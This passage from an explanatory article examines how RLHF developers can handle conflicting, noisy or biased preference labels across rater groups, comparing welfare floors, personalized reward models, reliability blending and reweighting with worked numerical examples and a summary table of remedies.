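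Setting a floor on how badly anyone can do on average can greatly reduce the overall benefit. Suppose 90 people gain 1 point from a short answer and lose 1 from a long one, while another 10 have the opposite preference. Always giving short answers produces an average benefit of 0.8 but leaves the ten at −1. A floor of −0.5 means giving short answers 75% of the time, which halves the average to 0.4. A floor of zero means giving each answer half the time, which reduces everyone's average benefit to zero. Real systems answer many kinds of question, so they can often compensate the ten on questions that the others care less about.

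Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on each person's benefit, using estimated preferences for 2,387 Community Alignment raters. Without floors, some people did worse than they would have with random choices, both under ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest average benefit. Floors prevented this but lowered the average benefit, and the loss grew as the floor rose toward zero. The paper plots this loss but gives no figure for it. Most of the loss came from a few people whose preferences were hard to accommodate, and removing one of them from the data would have made everyone else better off.

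Noise can undermine a floor as well. If poor measurement makes B's members seem to care less than they do, a true loss of 1 point may look like 0.3, and a floor of −0.5 won't protect them. A floor of zero avoids this problem, because shrinking a loss doesn't turn it into a gain. A limit on losses as a share of the most that each person could gain, which the paper also considers, avoids it too. But neither floor helps if the estimate is wrong about which answer a person prefers, and then everyone else is made worse off to protect a preference that nobody has.

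### A reward model for each person

A personalized reward model avoids the conflict by letting the chatbot give each user a different answer. This doesn't work for decisions that affect several people at once, such as who receives a donated kidney.

Fitting a separate model to each person also makes the quality of that person's own data more important. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a simple preference model to each person's choices. With about 57 comparisons per person in Community Alignment, these models predicted 74.5% of the choices kept out of training. With about 480 per person in the kidney data, they predicted 87.8%, although the kidney choices also involved fewer features. More flexible models raised this to 89.1%. In a dataset of trolley problems with 69 comparisons per person, the flexible models did worse than the simple ones for 199 of 200 people.

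People's inconsistency limits how well any of these methods can work. In the kidney study, people changed their answer to 6.9% of repeated questions, so no model of an individual could predict more than 93.1% of those choices.

Developers can make up for sparse data by blending each person's estimated preference with the average, giving less weight to noisier estimates. Phelps described the same rule for employers, and it has a similar drawback here. Suppose someone prefers long answers by 1 point, while people on average prefer short ones by 1 point. If the person's data have a reliability of 0.9, the blended estimate favors long answers by 0.8. At a reliability of 0.3, it favors short answers by 0.4, so the personalized model gives this person the short answers that people prefer on average. A similar effect may explain why the method that inferred each user's preferences had the widest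 gap between groups in the movie experiment with personalized GRPO.

### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | Bias | Noise | Coverage | Conflict of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labels from the group | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clearer instructions and better software | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Rescaling by a known accuracy | No | Yes, with many labels | No | No |
| Correction with clean labels | If the clean labels are unbiased | Yes | No | No |
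| Measurement model | If its assumptions are right | Partly | No | No |
| Sharing features across groups | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Max-min training or welfare floors | No | No | No | Limits the losses |
| Personalized reward models | No | No | No | Yes, if answers can differ |

Inverse-probability weighting addresses coverage. Weighting raters by reliability reduces noise, but it can make conflicts worse by treating dissent as error.

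Max-min training, welfare floors and personalized reward models all assume the developer already knows what each group wants. Using them before fixing the measurements risks protecting the wrong preferences.

### When to leave the weights alone

If a developer doesn't know why group B's labels look noisy, correcting them may do more harm than good. Suppose B's labels are accurate, and 65% favor the long answer because its members disagree. A developer who rescales the labels as if they were only 65% accurate would conclude that everyone in B prefers the long answer, and would count the preferences of the 35% who want the short one as errors.

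Extra weight can also amplify bias. Suppose A and B both want the short answer, but only 40% of B's labels are correct, compared with 90% of A's, because most of B's raters guess what is popular. With equal weights, 65% of all labels are correct. If a developer mistakes the bias for random noise and counts each of B's labels 2.7 times, as rescaling would require if B's labels were 65% accurate, the weighted share of correct labels falls to 54%, and the reward model gets worse for everyone, including B.

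Rescaling also gives the most weight to the least accurate labels. A careless rater who is right 52% of the time would count 25 times as much as a perfect one, so the method needs a way to exclude such raters.

But weighting all labels equally is not neutral. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that in ordinary RLHF, how much each person counts already depends on who ends up among the raters. If B's labels really are noisier, keeping the weights equal still leaves B with less say.

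A developer who knows nothing about the errors has no good reason to think that a particular set of new weights would be fairer. It makes more sense to leave the weights alone at first and spend the money on repeated comparisons, which are a cheap way to find large differences in consistency. Clearer instructions and software that works with screen readers are worth paying for in the meantime, because they can improve the labels whatever causes the errors.
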